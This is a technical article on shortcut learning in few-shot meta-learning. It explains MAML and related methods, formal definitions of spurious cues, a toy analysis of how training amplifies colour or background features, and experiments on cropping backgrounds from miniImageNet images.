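# Shortcut learning in few-shot meta-learning: how models come to rely on background and colour

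## Few-shot tasks, MAML and what counts as a shortcut

Few-shot classification is the task of recognising new classes from a handful of labelled examples of each. These are usually too few for a network to learn useful visual features, so it first trains on other classes. In meta-learning, this earlier training consists of many small few-shot tasks. A model learns a shortcut when it separates classes by features that only tend to occur with them, such as the background of a photograph or the colour of an object, and it fails when that correlation changes.

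Suppose a model has to tell birds from squirrels after seeing one labelled photograph of each: a bird on a tree branch and a squirrel on a lawn. It must then label new photographs in which the birds stand on grass and the squirrels sit on branches. The model could classify the animals by beak, wing and tail, or by whether the background is branch or grass. Both rules fit the labelled pair equally well, so which one it uses must depend on the model itself and its earlier training. The first rule gets the new photographs right, but the second gets every one of them wrong. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) uses the bird half of this example to illustrate the problem.

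### Episodes

Each such small problem is called an *episode*. Its *support set* holds the few labelled examples from which the model learns, and its *query set* holds further examples of the same classes, used to test it. An *N-way K-shot* episode has N classes and K labelled examples of each, hence N × K support images; the birds and squirrels make a 2-way 1-shot episode. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical set-up, with five classes per episode, one or five support images per class and 16 query images per class. A 5-way 1-shot episode therefore has five support images and 80 query images. The reported accuracy is an average over 600 episodes.

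Meta-training uses *base classes*, and testing uses *novel classes*, which are left out of meta-training. miniImageNet, a standard benchmark, has 100 classes of everyday photographs with 600 images per class, usually split into 64 base classes, 16 validation classes and 20 novel classes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, credit Vinyals and colleagues with the idea of using episodes in training as well as in testing, so that training resembles the test. Chen and colleagues train their one-shot models on 60,000 episodes.

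The model's outputs have no fixed meaning across episodes. The first output may stand for "dog" in one episode and "airplane" in the next, so the model has to use each episode's support set to work out what the labels refer to.

### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a way to do this with ordinary gradient descent. The method, MAML for short, is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters of a network, including those of the *encoder*, the layers that turn an image into features, and those of the *head*, the final classifier that takes those features as input. MAML searches for a starting value of θ from which a few gradient steps on a small support set produce a good classifier. One round of meta-training goes as follows.

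1. Draw a batch of episodes from the base classes.
2. For each episode *i*, compute the loss on its support set and take a gradient step from θ:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{support},i}(\theta)$$

3. Compute the loss of the adapted network θᵢ′ on the query set of the same episode.
4. Add up these query losses over the batch and move the starting point so as to lower the sum:

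$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{\text{query},i}(\theta_i')$$

Here α and β are step sizes. Step 2 is the *inner loop*, which may take several gradient steps instead of one. Step 4 is the *outer loop*. The inner loop changes only a temporary copy of the network, which is adapted to one episode and then discarded. The outer loop changes θ, the starting point that all later episodes share. At test time, only the inner loop runs, on the support set of a novel episode.

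The two sets of images therefore have quite different roles. The outer loop differentiates the query loss with respect to θ although it evaluates that loss at θᵢ′, and for a single inner step the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{query},i}(\theta_i') = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{support},i}(\theta)\right) \nabla_{\theta_i'} L_{\text{query},i}(\theta_i')$$

The support images determine both the point θᵢ′ and the matrix of second derivatives in the bracket. Working with that matrix takes a lot of computation, so Finn and colleagues tried leaving it out. Without it, accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet hardly changed, at 48.07% rather than 48.70% with one shot and 63.15% rather than 63.11% with five. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from the query gradient at the adapted parameters. To a good approximation, then, the lasting changes to the network push it towards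 whatever would have made the adapted copy do better on the query images.

A toy experiment from the same paper illustrates what accumulates in θ. Each task was to fit a sine wave from a few points, with an amplitude and phase that varied from task to task. When all the points lay in one half of the input range, the MAML-trained network still predicted the curve correctly in the other half. The points alone don't determine the curve there, but the network had learned the sine shape from the training tasks.

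### Other ways to learn an episode

The experiments on shortcuts compare MAML with several other methods, which differ from it mainly in what they fit to the support set. Two make small changes to the inner loop. ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), from *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019), adapts only the head and leaves the encoder as the outer loop trained it. BOIL ("body only update in inner loop"), from *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020), adapts the encoder and freezes the head, so the features have to change. If the inner step size is α_b for the encoder and α_h for the head, MAML usually sets α_b = α_h > 0, ANIL sets α_b = 0, and BOIL sets α_h = 0.

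*Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) presents R2D2, which holds the encoder fixed within an episode and computes the head in a single calculation by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Prototypical networks also have no inner gradient steps. They average the features of each class's support images into a "prototype" and assign a query image to the class with the nearest prototype.

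Plain pretraining with fine-tuning does not use episodes during training. The network learns to classify all the base classes, as an ordinary classifier does. At test time, fine-tuning trains a new head, and sometimes the encoder too, on the support set. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) found this a strong baseline in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, as Chen and colleagues had with a version that compares directions in feature space.

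### Spurious cues and shortcuts

In the episode with the squirrels it is obvious that the branch is beside the point. A definition has to sort the less obvious cases too. Zheng and colleagues give one that a program can check. Let D_c be the set of test images of class *c*, and let a detector list the attributes in each image. The class *c* and an attribute *a* form a spurious correlation if and only if

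1. at least one image in D_c has the attribute *a*, and
2. at least one image in D_c lacks it.

The attribute *a* is then a *spurious cue* for *c*. For example, "branch" is a spurious cue for birds because only some birds sit on branches, whereas an attribute shared by every image of the class would not qualify. FewSTAB, the benchmark Zheng and colleagues built on this definition, uses an image-captioning model as the detector and takes the nouns and adjectives in its captions as the attributes.

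A *shortcut* is a decision rule that depends on a spurious cue instead of the properties that define the class. A dataset can contain a spurious cue without the trained model learning a shortcut from it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. This definition fits the birds and squirrels example and explains how a shortcut can go unnoticed, since the rule classifies every query image correctly as long as the birds in the query images are still on branches.

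The colour of a ripe fruit is a harder case. If the class is "tomato" and some of the photographs show green tomatoes, red is a spurious cue. This makes sense, because a model that relies on red will miss the unripe ones. If the class is "ripe tomato" and the photographs show only red varieties, the second condition fails and red is no longer spurious. That also seems right, because people judge ripeness in tomatoes largely by a change of colour. But adding one photograph of a variety that stays green when ripe makes red spurious again, although neither the other tomatoes nor the meaning of "ripe" has changed. Whether a cue counts as spurious therefore depends on which photographs happen to be in the set.

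The definition can also miss spurious cues and wrongly include useful ones. If the photographer put every ripe tomato on a white plate, the plate would not count as spurious because it is always present, though it plainly has nothing to do with ripeness. Conversely, a bird's tail is out of the frame in some photographs, so "tail" is a spurious cue for "bird" under the definition, even though Zheng and colleagues list it among the attributes that a good classifier should use.

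*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) avoids the problem with the plate by defining spurious correlations relative to the task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. Someone therefore has to decide which features are relevant, and for the tomato that depends on the purpose. Colour is part of the task if the labels come from a person who sorts fruit by eye, but if they come from a measurement of sugar content, colour is only something that usually accompanies it.

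Researchers do not use a single rule to decide what counts as a shortcut. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed a first sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a human would use, or did harm. These criteria can disagree. For example, people use redness to judge whether fruit is ripe, but the correlation fails on new data that include a variety that stays green when ripe.

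There is still a strong practical argument for using the two-condition definition in experiments. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires images of the class without that cue, and the second condition guarantees that some exist. No selection of existing photographs could expose a reliance on the white plate. It is probably sensible to use the two conditions to identify which attributes can be tested, and then judge from the task which of those are inessential. By that standard, background is nearly always a spurious cue in object recognition, while colour is spurious for vases and cars but has to be argued case by case for fruit.

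The source of the correlation also matters. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates correlations that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of only one class. Few-shot learning adds a source of the second kind because every support set is a tiny sample. Suppose that branches appear in 60% of bird photographs and 10% of squirrel photographs. In a one-shot episode, the chance that the bird has a branch and the squirrel has none is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. With five shots, the chance that all five birds have one and no squirrel does is about 5%. These figures are for a single cue, but there are many candidates. The captioning model in FewSTAB found 1,111 distinct attributes in the test images of miniImageNet, about 190 per class. In a small support set, at least one is likely to separate the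 classes by chance.

### A broken pairing is not a change of domain

Few-shot models can also fail because the encoder was not trained on the kind of image in the test, a problem that has little to do with cues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MetaCoCo*, give the example of a model trained on miniImageNet and tested on EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images of land in ten categories such as forest, river and highway. As *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) notes, these images lack the perspective of ordinary photographs. The support and query images both come from the satellite, so the features that separate the classes in one set may well separate them in the other, but the encoder has not learned to represent such images. In the bird and squirrel example, the encoder represents the images well, but the classification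 rule based on its features is wrong. More support images should help with the satellite task, but they do not help with the birds if every additional bird is also on a branch.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, make the difference exact. Let *p* and *q* be the distributions of the training and the test data, and let *z* range over features that do not determine the label. Some values of *z* occur in only one of the two distributions; call that set S. The others occur in both; call that set T. The two kinds of shift are

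$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

*Diversity shift*, the first quantity, measures how much of the data in each distribution has features that the other lacks. *Correlation shift*, the second, measures how much the labels that go with the same feature differ between the two distributions. Both lie between 0 and 1. To apply them to the opening episode, let *p* describe its support set, *q* its query set and *z* the background, with sums in place of the integrals. Branch and grass each make up half of both sets, so the diversity shift is 0. An animal on a branch is a bird with probability 1 in the support set and 0 in the query set, and the reverse is true for grass, so the correlation shift is 1. If the query animals stood on snow and sand instead, the diversity shift would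 be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

That last variation shows that the distinction also applies within benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe a test for spurious correlations that trains a model in some contexts and tests it in others it has not seen, but under the formulas of Ye and colleagues, an unseen context is diversity shift. The distinction matters for remedies because Ye and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they compared for generalising to shifted data beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Good results on satellite images therefore don't show that a method stops a model from relying on branches.

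In few-shot learning, the pairing of class and background can change at two points. The first is within an episode, between the support and query sets. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tests for this with sounds over background noise. In *matched* episodes the query set keeps the support set's pairing of class and background, and in *mismatched* episodes it does not. The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy on matched episodes minus the accuracy on mismatched ones. Papers often label the two kinds of episode IID and OOD, respectively. The pairing can also change between meta-training and testing. Zhang and colleagues define the problem this way, as a model's reliance on contexts that accompanied the base classes but no longer do so in use. The effect of this second change is indirect, because the novel classes have new labels. A link between "dog" and autumn leaves does not help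 a model recognise cats. But the encoder can still represent autumn leaves prominently after the classes change, so the model can rely on them when they happen to separate the classes in a new support set.

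## How MAML's two training loops come to favour a spurious cue

A support set of a few images often fits several rules equally well by chance. A small calculation with two features explains most of why the adapted network then follows one of those rules rather than another.

### How often an irrelevant attribute separates the classes

Take a 2-way K-shot episode and a yes/no attribute, say a fence in the picture, that half of all images have whatever their class. The support set contains 2K images. The fence separates them perfectly if every image of one class has it and no image of the other does. This can happen in two ways, each with probability (1/2)^(2K), so

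$$P = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2K}$$

The probability that the fence predicts the labels perfectly is 1/2 in a one-shot episode and about 0.002 in a five-shot episode.

Images also have many such attributes. With M independent ones, the chance that at least one separates the support set is 1 − (1 − P)^M. For 20 attributes, this is nearly certain with one shot and about 4% with five. For 1,000 attributes, it would be 86% even with five shots. The 86% figure is too high for real photographs, because most attributes appear in far fewer than half of images and many occur together. An attribute found in 10% of images separates a five-shot support set only about once in 85,000 episodes. The same effect is known in statistics from data with many variables. In simulations with a sample size of 60, *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) found that the largest correlation between one variable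 and a set of unrelated variables was higher when the set was larger.

Some episodes are deliberately ambiguous. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) built such episodes from CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. In its test episodes, three attributes separate the support images, but any two of the three may define the class in the query set. MAML had low accuracy on a similar task in *Connecting Context-specific Adaptation in Humans to Meta-learning* (2020), which used one positive and one negative image. A method that also received a vector indicating the two relevant attributes did better.

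More support images help against accidental cues. Suppose each support image scores +1 if it fits a given pairing of attribute and class and −1 if it doesn't. For the fence, the expected average score is 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√(2K), which falls from 0.71 with one shot to 0.32 with five. If 90% of birds and 10% of squirrels are on branches, the expected average for the branch is 0.8 however many images there are. With one shot, the average has a 19% chance of being zero or negative, in which case the support set gives no evidence for the usual pairing or favours the opposite one. With five shots, the chance is 0.2%. Extra images therefore make a systematic cue more dependable, which may be part of the reason why Abu Ayoub and colleagues measured larger accuracy gaps with five shots than with one for ANIL and R2D2.

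### One inner step on two features

The next example is an illustration and leaves out a great deal. Each image has a shape *s* and a colour *c*, both coded as +1 or −1, and a label *y* that is also +1 or −1. The encoder turns the image into two numbers:

$$\phi(x) = (a_s s,\; a_c c)$$

The amplitudes a_s and a_c measure how strongly the encoder represents shape and colour. As in ANIL, the inner loop keeps these amplitudes fixed and fits only the head, a pair of weights *w* = (w_s, w_c). The model predicts the sign of *w*·φ(x). Shape and colour both agree with the label in every support image, so *s* = *c* = *y*.

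The loss for one image is log(1 + e^(−m)), where *m* = *y*(*w*·φ(x)) is the *margin*. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means a more confident prediction. If the head starts at zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is −½*y*φ(x), which equals −½(a_s, a_c) for every support image. One gradient step of size α = 2 therefore gives

$$w' = (a_s,\; a_c)$$

The head now weights each feature by its amplitude. For a query image, multiplying by the features brings in the amplitude a second time. Shape always agrees with the label, but colour may agree or be reversed, so the margin is

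$$m_{\text{kept}} = a_s^2 + a_c^2, \qquad m_{\text{reversed}} = a_s^2 - a_c^2$$

With a_s fixed at 1, an encoder with a_c = 1.5 gives a margin of 3.25 when the colour pairing holds and −1.25 when it is reversed, so the model labels every query correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. An encoder with a_c = 0.5 gives margins of 1.25 and 0.75, so all predictions are correct. The accuracy gap between the two colour conditions is therefore 100 percentage points for the first encoder and zero for the second. The support images and the inner step are identical for both encoders, so this difference comes entirely from how each one scales colour.

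### The amplitude that minimises the query loss

In meta-training, the outer loop adjusts the encoder to lower the query loss. Suppose that a share *p* of the query images keeps the support set's pairing of colour and class, while the rest reverse it. Fix a_s² at 1 and write *u* for a_c². The expected query loss is

$$L(u) = p\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(1+u)}\right) + (1-p)\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(1-u)}\right)$$

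and its derivative is

$$L'(u) = -\frac{p}{1+e^{1+u}} + \frac{1-p}{1+e^{1-u}}$$

The negative term is the benefit of a larger colour feature on queries that keep the pairing, and the positive term is its cost on reversed ones. At *u* = 0 the derivative is (1 − 2p)/(1 + e), which is negative as soon as *p* exceeds one half. Any colour cue that is right more often than wrong is therefore worth some amplitude, even though shape is right every time. The loss is convex in *u*, so it has a single minimum. Setting the derivative to zero and writing *v* for e^u gives a quadratic equation:

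$$(1-p)\,e\,v^2 - (2p-1)\,v - p\,e = 0$$

For *p* = 0.9 the positive root is *v* ≈ 4.81, so the best a_c² is about 1.57. The margin on a reversed query is then 1 − 1.57 = −0.57, and the model gets it wrong. Reversed queries go wrong whenever the best *u* is above 1. Putting *u* = 1 into L′(u) = 0 gives the share at which this starts:

$$p^* = \frac{1+e^2}{3+e^2} \approx 0.81$$

| Share of queries that keep the pairing | Best a_c² | Margin if kept | Margin if reversed |
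|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 1.57 | 2.57 | −0.57 |
| 95% | 2.17 | 3.17 | −1.17 |
| 99% | 3.65 | 4.65 | −2.65 |

In the 90% row, the encoder with the lowest loss gets one query in ten wrong, although an encoder that ignored colour would classify every query correctly. This happens because the loss also depends on confidence. Without colour, every margin is 1 and the average loss is 0.31. With a_c² at 1.57, the encoder is more confident on nine queries in ten, which lowers the average loss to 0.17 despite the error on the tenth. Putting more reversed images into the query sets would lower *p* and therefore the colour amplitude that minimises the loss.

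The 81% threshold depends on the particular numbers chosen. An inner step of size α multiplies every margin by α/2 and changes the threshold to (1 + e^α)/(3 + e^α), which is 65% for α = 1 and 97% for α = 4. The general trend depends less on these numbers, and it agrees with Abu Ayoub and colleagues' finding that the accuracy gap grows with the strength of the correlation.

Fixing a_s² at 1 matters more. If the sum a_s² + a_c² were fixed instead, the margin on queries that keep the pairing of shape and colour would be the same however the sum was split. Shifting the split from colour to shape would improve the margin on queries that reverse it, so the best a_c would be zero. If a_s could grow without limit, shape alone could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The example therefore produces a shortcut only because it assumes that images and networks make shape harder to amplify than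 colour, which does not follow from the two loops.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a difference of this kind is enough to produce a shortcut in ordinary supervised training. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature always equalled the label. Another matched the label in 90% of examples but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data. It scored below 40% on test data in which the large feature matched the label only 10% of the time, although the small feature still always matched it.

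With logistic loss on separable data, gradient descent moves towards the classifier that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest weights. This favours the shortcut, because a large feature needs only a small weight. The classifier can still fit the 10% of training examples that the shortcut gets wrong by using their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that, with enough noise dimensions and a large enough scale for the shortcut, the classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. They did not study meta-learning, but their result counters the objection that training must eventually favour a perfect feature.

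### What each loop contributes

So far, red has always appeared with the same class, but in actual meta-training both the classes and their labels change from episode to episode. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that if each class kept one label, a single network could learn to label all the base classes directly and ignore the support set, and would then do badly on novel classes. The usual precaution is to assign the labels at random in each episode, and *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) notes that this is the default for miniImageNet episodes.

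Random labels rule out a stored rule such as "red means class 1", because it would be wrong in half of the episodes. They do not stop the network from using colour. To see this in the example, let σ_s and σ_c be signs, +1 or −1, drawn afresh for each episode, and let the support images satisfy *s* = σ_s*y* and *c* = σ_c*y*. The inner step now gives

$$w' = (\sigma_s a_s,\; \sigma_c a_c)$$

Each sign appears squared in the query margin and so drops out, leaving a_s² ± a_c² as before. The inner loop learns from the support set whether red means class 1 or class 2 in the current episode. The outer loop cannot store that mapping, but over many episodes it can learn that colour is a useful cue.

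Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, observed both effects in a different kind of meta-learner. They trained a transformer to read a sequence of labelled examples and then classify a query, with no gradient steps at test time. The images showed landbirds and waterbirds, 90% of each class had its usual background, and the training queries came from the same data. At first the transformer memorised the task, and it did no better with 512 labelled examples than with two. The researchers then shuffled the order of the image features differently in each sequence, so that no fixed rule could work. The transformer began to use the examples, but it was still about five percentage points less accurate on the worst combination of bird and background than on the common ones.

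The five-point gap is modest, probably because the image features came from a large pretrained encoder that represents objects much more clearly than backgrounds. A linear classifier trained on 512 examples could identify the bird type from these features with about 95% accuracy, but the background with only about 65%. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version by adding a strong background signal to the features. On that version, a transformer trained on queries without the correlation did much better than one trained in the standard way, even when both used shuffled features. They point out that nothing in the standard method prevents the model from using the correlation, because it holds for the queries as well as the labelled examples.

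The inner loop is also what allows the encoder to learn features whose meaning changes between tasks. Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, analysed tasks in which the label is a linear function of the input. Each task has its own function, but all of them depend on the same few directions in the input space. A matrix B* holds those directions, and a vector w*ᵢ says how task *i* combines them. The network is an encoder matrix *B* followed by a head. Let wᵢ be the head after adaptation to task *i*. With unlimited data per task and without second derivatives, the outer loop of ANIL updates the encoder by

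$$B \leftarrow B\left(I - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top\right) + B_*\,\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i w_{*,i}\, w_i^\top$$

The first term shrinks what the encoder already contains, and the second adds directions that the tasks use. Because the adapted heads differ from task to task, the sum covers all of those directions. Without an inner loop, all tasks would share one head, and the update could add only one direction at a time, set by the average task. In the shape and colour example, random signs make that average zero, so neither feature would help a network that never adapted.

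Collins and colleagues proved that ANIL recovers the shared directions, B*, at an exponential rate. MAML does too, but only from a better starting point, because changing the encoder in the inner loop can interfere with the recovery. In the theorem, any direction that predicts labels across tasks belongs to B*, whether it represents a proper feature or a spurious one.

Kao, Chiu and Chen (2021), in *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification*, come closest to the linear example. They also set the head to zero, take one inner step and leave the encoder fixed during that step. The step adds the support features to the head, so the model then scores a query image by its similarity to the support images. For a query *x* with label *y*, the outer loop's effect on the encoder is that of the loss

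$$L_x = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',\,t)}\left[\left(\hat{y}_t - 1_{t=y}\right)\phi(x')^\top \phi(x)\right]$$

where (x′, *t*) runs over the support images and their labels, ŷₜ is the predicted probability of class *t* for the query, and the bracket with ŷₜ counts as a constant. That bracket is negative when the two images belong to the same class and positive otherwise. Training therefore makes images of the same class more similar and images of different classes less so. Kao and colleagues confirmed this on miniImageNet by measuring the similarities directly. They did not test spurious cues, but the formula applies to anything the images have in common. If the support and query pictures of a bird both contain a branch, representing the branch more strongly makes them more similar.

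This analysis also applies to MAML with or without second derivatives. In the linear example, omitting them means ignoring the effect of a_c on the head, which halves the gradient with respect to a_c but does not move the minimum.

### Accidental cues and the query set

The outer loop removes much of the danger from accidental cues. If colour separates the support set by chance and has no relation to the class in the query set, *p* is one half and the best a_c is zero. Over many episodes, the encoder should gradually stop representing a fence that never helps with the queries.

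Yüksel, Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *First-order ANIL provably learns representations despite overparametrization*, proved a version of this. Their set-up resembles that of Collins and colleagues, but each task has only *m* support examples and the encoder has room for more directions than the tasks use. In the limit of infinitely many tasks, the encoder loses every direction that the tasks do not use. If the tasks use *k* directions equally, each with variance *c* in the task weights, and the label noise has variance σ², the squared amplitude of each used direction tends to

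$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{m\,c}{(m+1)\,c + k\,c + \sigma^2}$$

This corresponds to a_s² and a_c² in the example. It grows with the number of support examples, because a head fitted to very few examples is unreliable and smaller features limit the resulting error. Yüksel and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds when tasks use some directions more than others. The formula would then give the more useful directions larger amplitudes. The encoder loses the useless directions because support sets are small. With unlimited support data, the head would pick up no accidental correlations, so the useless directions would do no harm and would stay in the encoder.

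Scoring the model on separate query images is essential. Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021), in *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*, compared the usual split between support and query images with a variant that uses all of a task's images in both loops. They proved that, in a linear setting, a low query loss under the split guarantees that the encoder keeps only the useful directions, while the variant gives no such guarantee. The split also gave better results on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and on miniImageNet. In the example, reusing the support images as queries sets *p* to 1 for every cue that fits them, accidental or not, so the loss keeps falling as the amplitude grows.

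The split between support and query images does not protect against a systematic cue. If both sets come from the same collection, in which 90% of birds are on branches, the branch also helps the model classify most of the query images. The theorems of Collins, Saunshi, Yüksel and their colleagues don't cover the case where a useful feature and a spurious one are correlated, because they assume uncorrelated input features. A cue that is systematic only among the base classes, like the autumn leaves around the dogs, also gets a large amplitude, which the encoder keeps when it is applied to novel classes.

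Having more information about the task can make a model more easily misled by a shortcut. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) shows this in a synthetic experiment where each input consists of two measurements of the label, one very noisy and the other nearly exact. An irrelevant variable distorts them in opposite directions, so adding the two cancels the distortion, whereas using the nearly exact one alone is a shortcut. Both also contain an offset that differs from task to task. McConnell used a neural process, a network that condenses the support set into a summary and bases its predictions on that. Giving it the offset made the shortcut easier to read, which improved its predictions as long as the irrelevant variable kept its relation to the label, but made them much worse in few-shot tests where the relation changed. The experiment did not use MAML, though the causal argument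 behind it does not depend on the choice of network.

### Where the example is too simple

Real inner loops often take several steps, and MAML adapts the encoder as well as the head, but neither changes the outcome in this example. Every support image pushes the head in the same direction, so extra steps enlarge all the margins without changing their signs. If the encoder adapts too, the first step leaves it unchanged because the head is still zero, and later steps multiply a_s and a_c by the same factor. The number of steps can matter with real support images, because they differ from one another. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MAML, trained with one inner step on different groups of miniImageNet tasks, underfitted the complex ones and overfitted the simple ones. Holding the encoder fixed is a milder simplification than taking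 one step. Raghu and colleagues found that MAML mostly reuses the features it starts with, and that performance on test tasks depends almost entirely on the quality of those features.

The zero head is also a simplification, because ordinary MAML trains the starting head. Kao and colleagues show that each outer update adds features of the latest query images to the head. These features interfere with the next episode, and resetting the head to zero before testing raised accuracy. In the linear setting of Yüksel and colleagues, however, the trained network converges to a starting point that outputs zero for every input until it adapts to a support set. Starting the example from zero therefore seems a fair approximation to a fully trained model.

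The example's largest omission is depth, and some of the evidence on depth appears to contradict the example. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its *availability*. They trained networks on 3,200 examples with two features, controlling availability mainly through amplitude, as in the example. They measured bias as how far a network's reliance on the more available feature exceeded that of a statistically optimal classifier. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation was enough to create it, and it grew with depth. When the difference in amplitude was large enough, the networks relied more on the available feature even when it was the poorer predictor.

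Amplitude matters more to the linear head in the example than this evidence would suggest, probably because the example has much less data. In 3,200 examples the two features often disagree, so a linear model can learn how much weight to give each and compensate for a small amplitude with a large weight. In the example's support set they never disagree, so the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them, and a gradient step from zero divides it by amplitude. The experiment of Puli and colleagues falls between these cases because its features disagreed in 10% of examples, but there were enough noise dimensions to memorise those examples. The findings of Hermann and colleagues imply that the problem is worse for a deep encoder, because nonlinear layers add their own bias towards available features.

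Recent theory suggests that the short inner loop could add to this preference. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, show that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variance in the data. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour almost at once and the digit only later. They also find that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the defining features. MAML's inner loop takes a few steps on the whole support set, so it stops early and lacks that randomness. However, Li and colleagues analysed ordinary training and assumed that separate parts of the network handle the two kinds of feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a cue's availability, measured in a trained network, rises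 with its correlation with the label. A cue that is reliable in the training data is therefore both a better predictor and easier for the network to extract.

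## Why the cue is so often background or colour

The shape and colour example relied on the assumption that colour is easier to amplify than shape. Experiments suggest that something similar holds for background, texture and colour in real networks, although the evidence is much better for background than for colour.

### Cropping the background away

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, tested the role of background by removing it. They took 100 images from each of 27 base classes of miniImageNet and 40 from each of its 20 novel classes, and cropped every image by hand to a rectangle around the object. This gave them two versions of the same 2,700 training images and 800 test images, one with the background and one with little besides the object.

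Luo and colleagues trained a prototypical network on episodes and a cosine classifier by ordinary pretraining, both with the same 12-layer encoder. At test time, both models assign a query image to the class whose prototype is closest in direction to the image's embedding, so the two differ only in how they were trained. Luo and colleagues did not test MAML.

The *Appendix for Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) gives the full results for 5-way episodes as percentages. "Mixed" means that the model was trained on the cropped version of each training image half of the time.

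| Model | Training images | Original tests, 1-shot | Original tests, 5-shot | Cropped tests, 1-shot | Cropped tests, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Original | 45.29 | 62.73 | 49.03 | 66.75 |
| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 44.84 | 60.85 | 52.22 | 68.65 |
| Cosine classifier | Mixed | 46.02 | 62.91 | 51.87 | 68.98 |
| Prototypical network | Original | 40.57 | 52.74 | 44.24 | 56.75 |
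| Prototypical network | Cropped | 40.25 | 53.25 | 46.93 | 61.16 |
| Prototypical network | Mixed | 45.25 | 59.23 | 50.72 | 64.96 |

Cropping the test images raised accuracy in every case, by about four points for models trained on original images and by seven or eight for models trained on crops. Luo and colleagues conclude that background in test images lowers accuracy. However, cropping also enlarges the object, and some of the gain may come from this better view. The average ant, for example, fills only a quarter of its photograph, so it appears about twice as wide and twice as tall when the crop is enlarged to the same frame.

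Training on crops also helped on cropped tests, by 1.9 points for the cosine classifier and 4.4 for the prototypical network with five shots. Luo and colleagues infer that models trained on the original images had relied too little on the objects. The gain could instead come from making the training images more like the test images. They reply that all their models trained with random cropping, so those trained on original images had also trained on close-ups. This only partly answers the objection, because a random crop often cuts through the object or misses it.

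The prototypical network did almost four points better on cropped tests when trained on both original and cropped images than when trained only on crops, so similarity to the test images is not all that matters. Mixed training also helped on original tests, with a gain of more than six points with five shots. When the network trained on either version alone, its training error fell to zero within ten epochs while its validation error stayed high. With only 2,700 training images, adding a second version of each may have helped mainly by making them harder to memorise. Luo and colleagues say they do not know what shortcut the network found in the crops. The cosine classifier gained little from mixing, so its smaller improvement is probably the safer estimate of how much background in the training images hurts performance.

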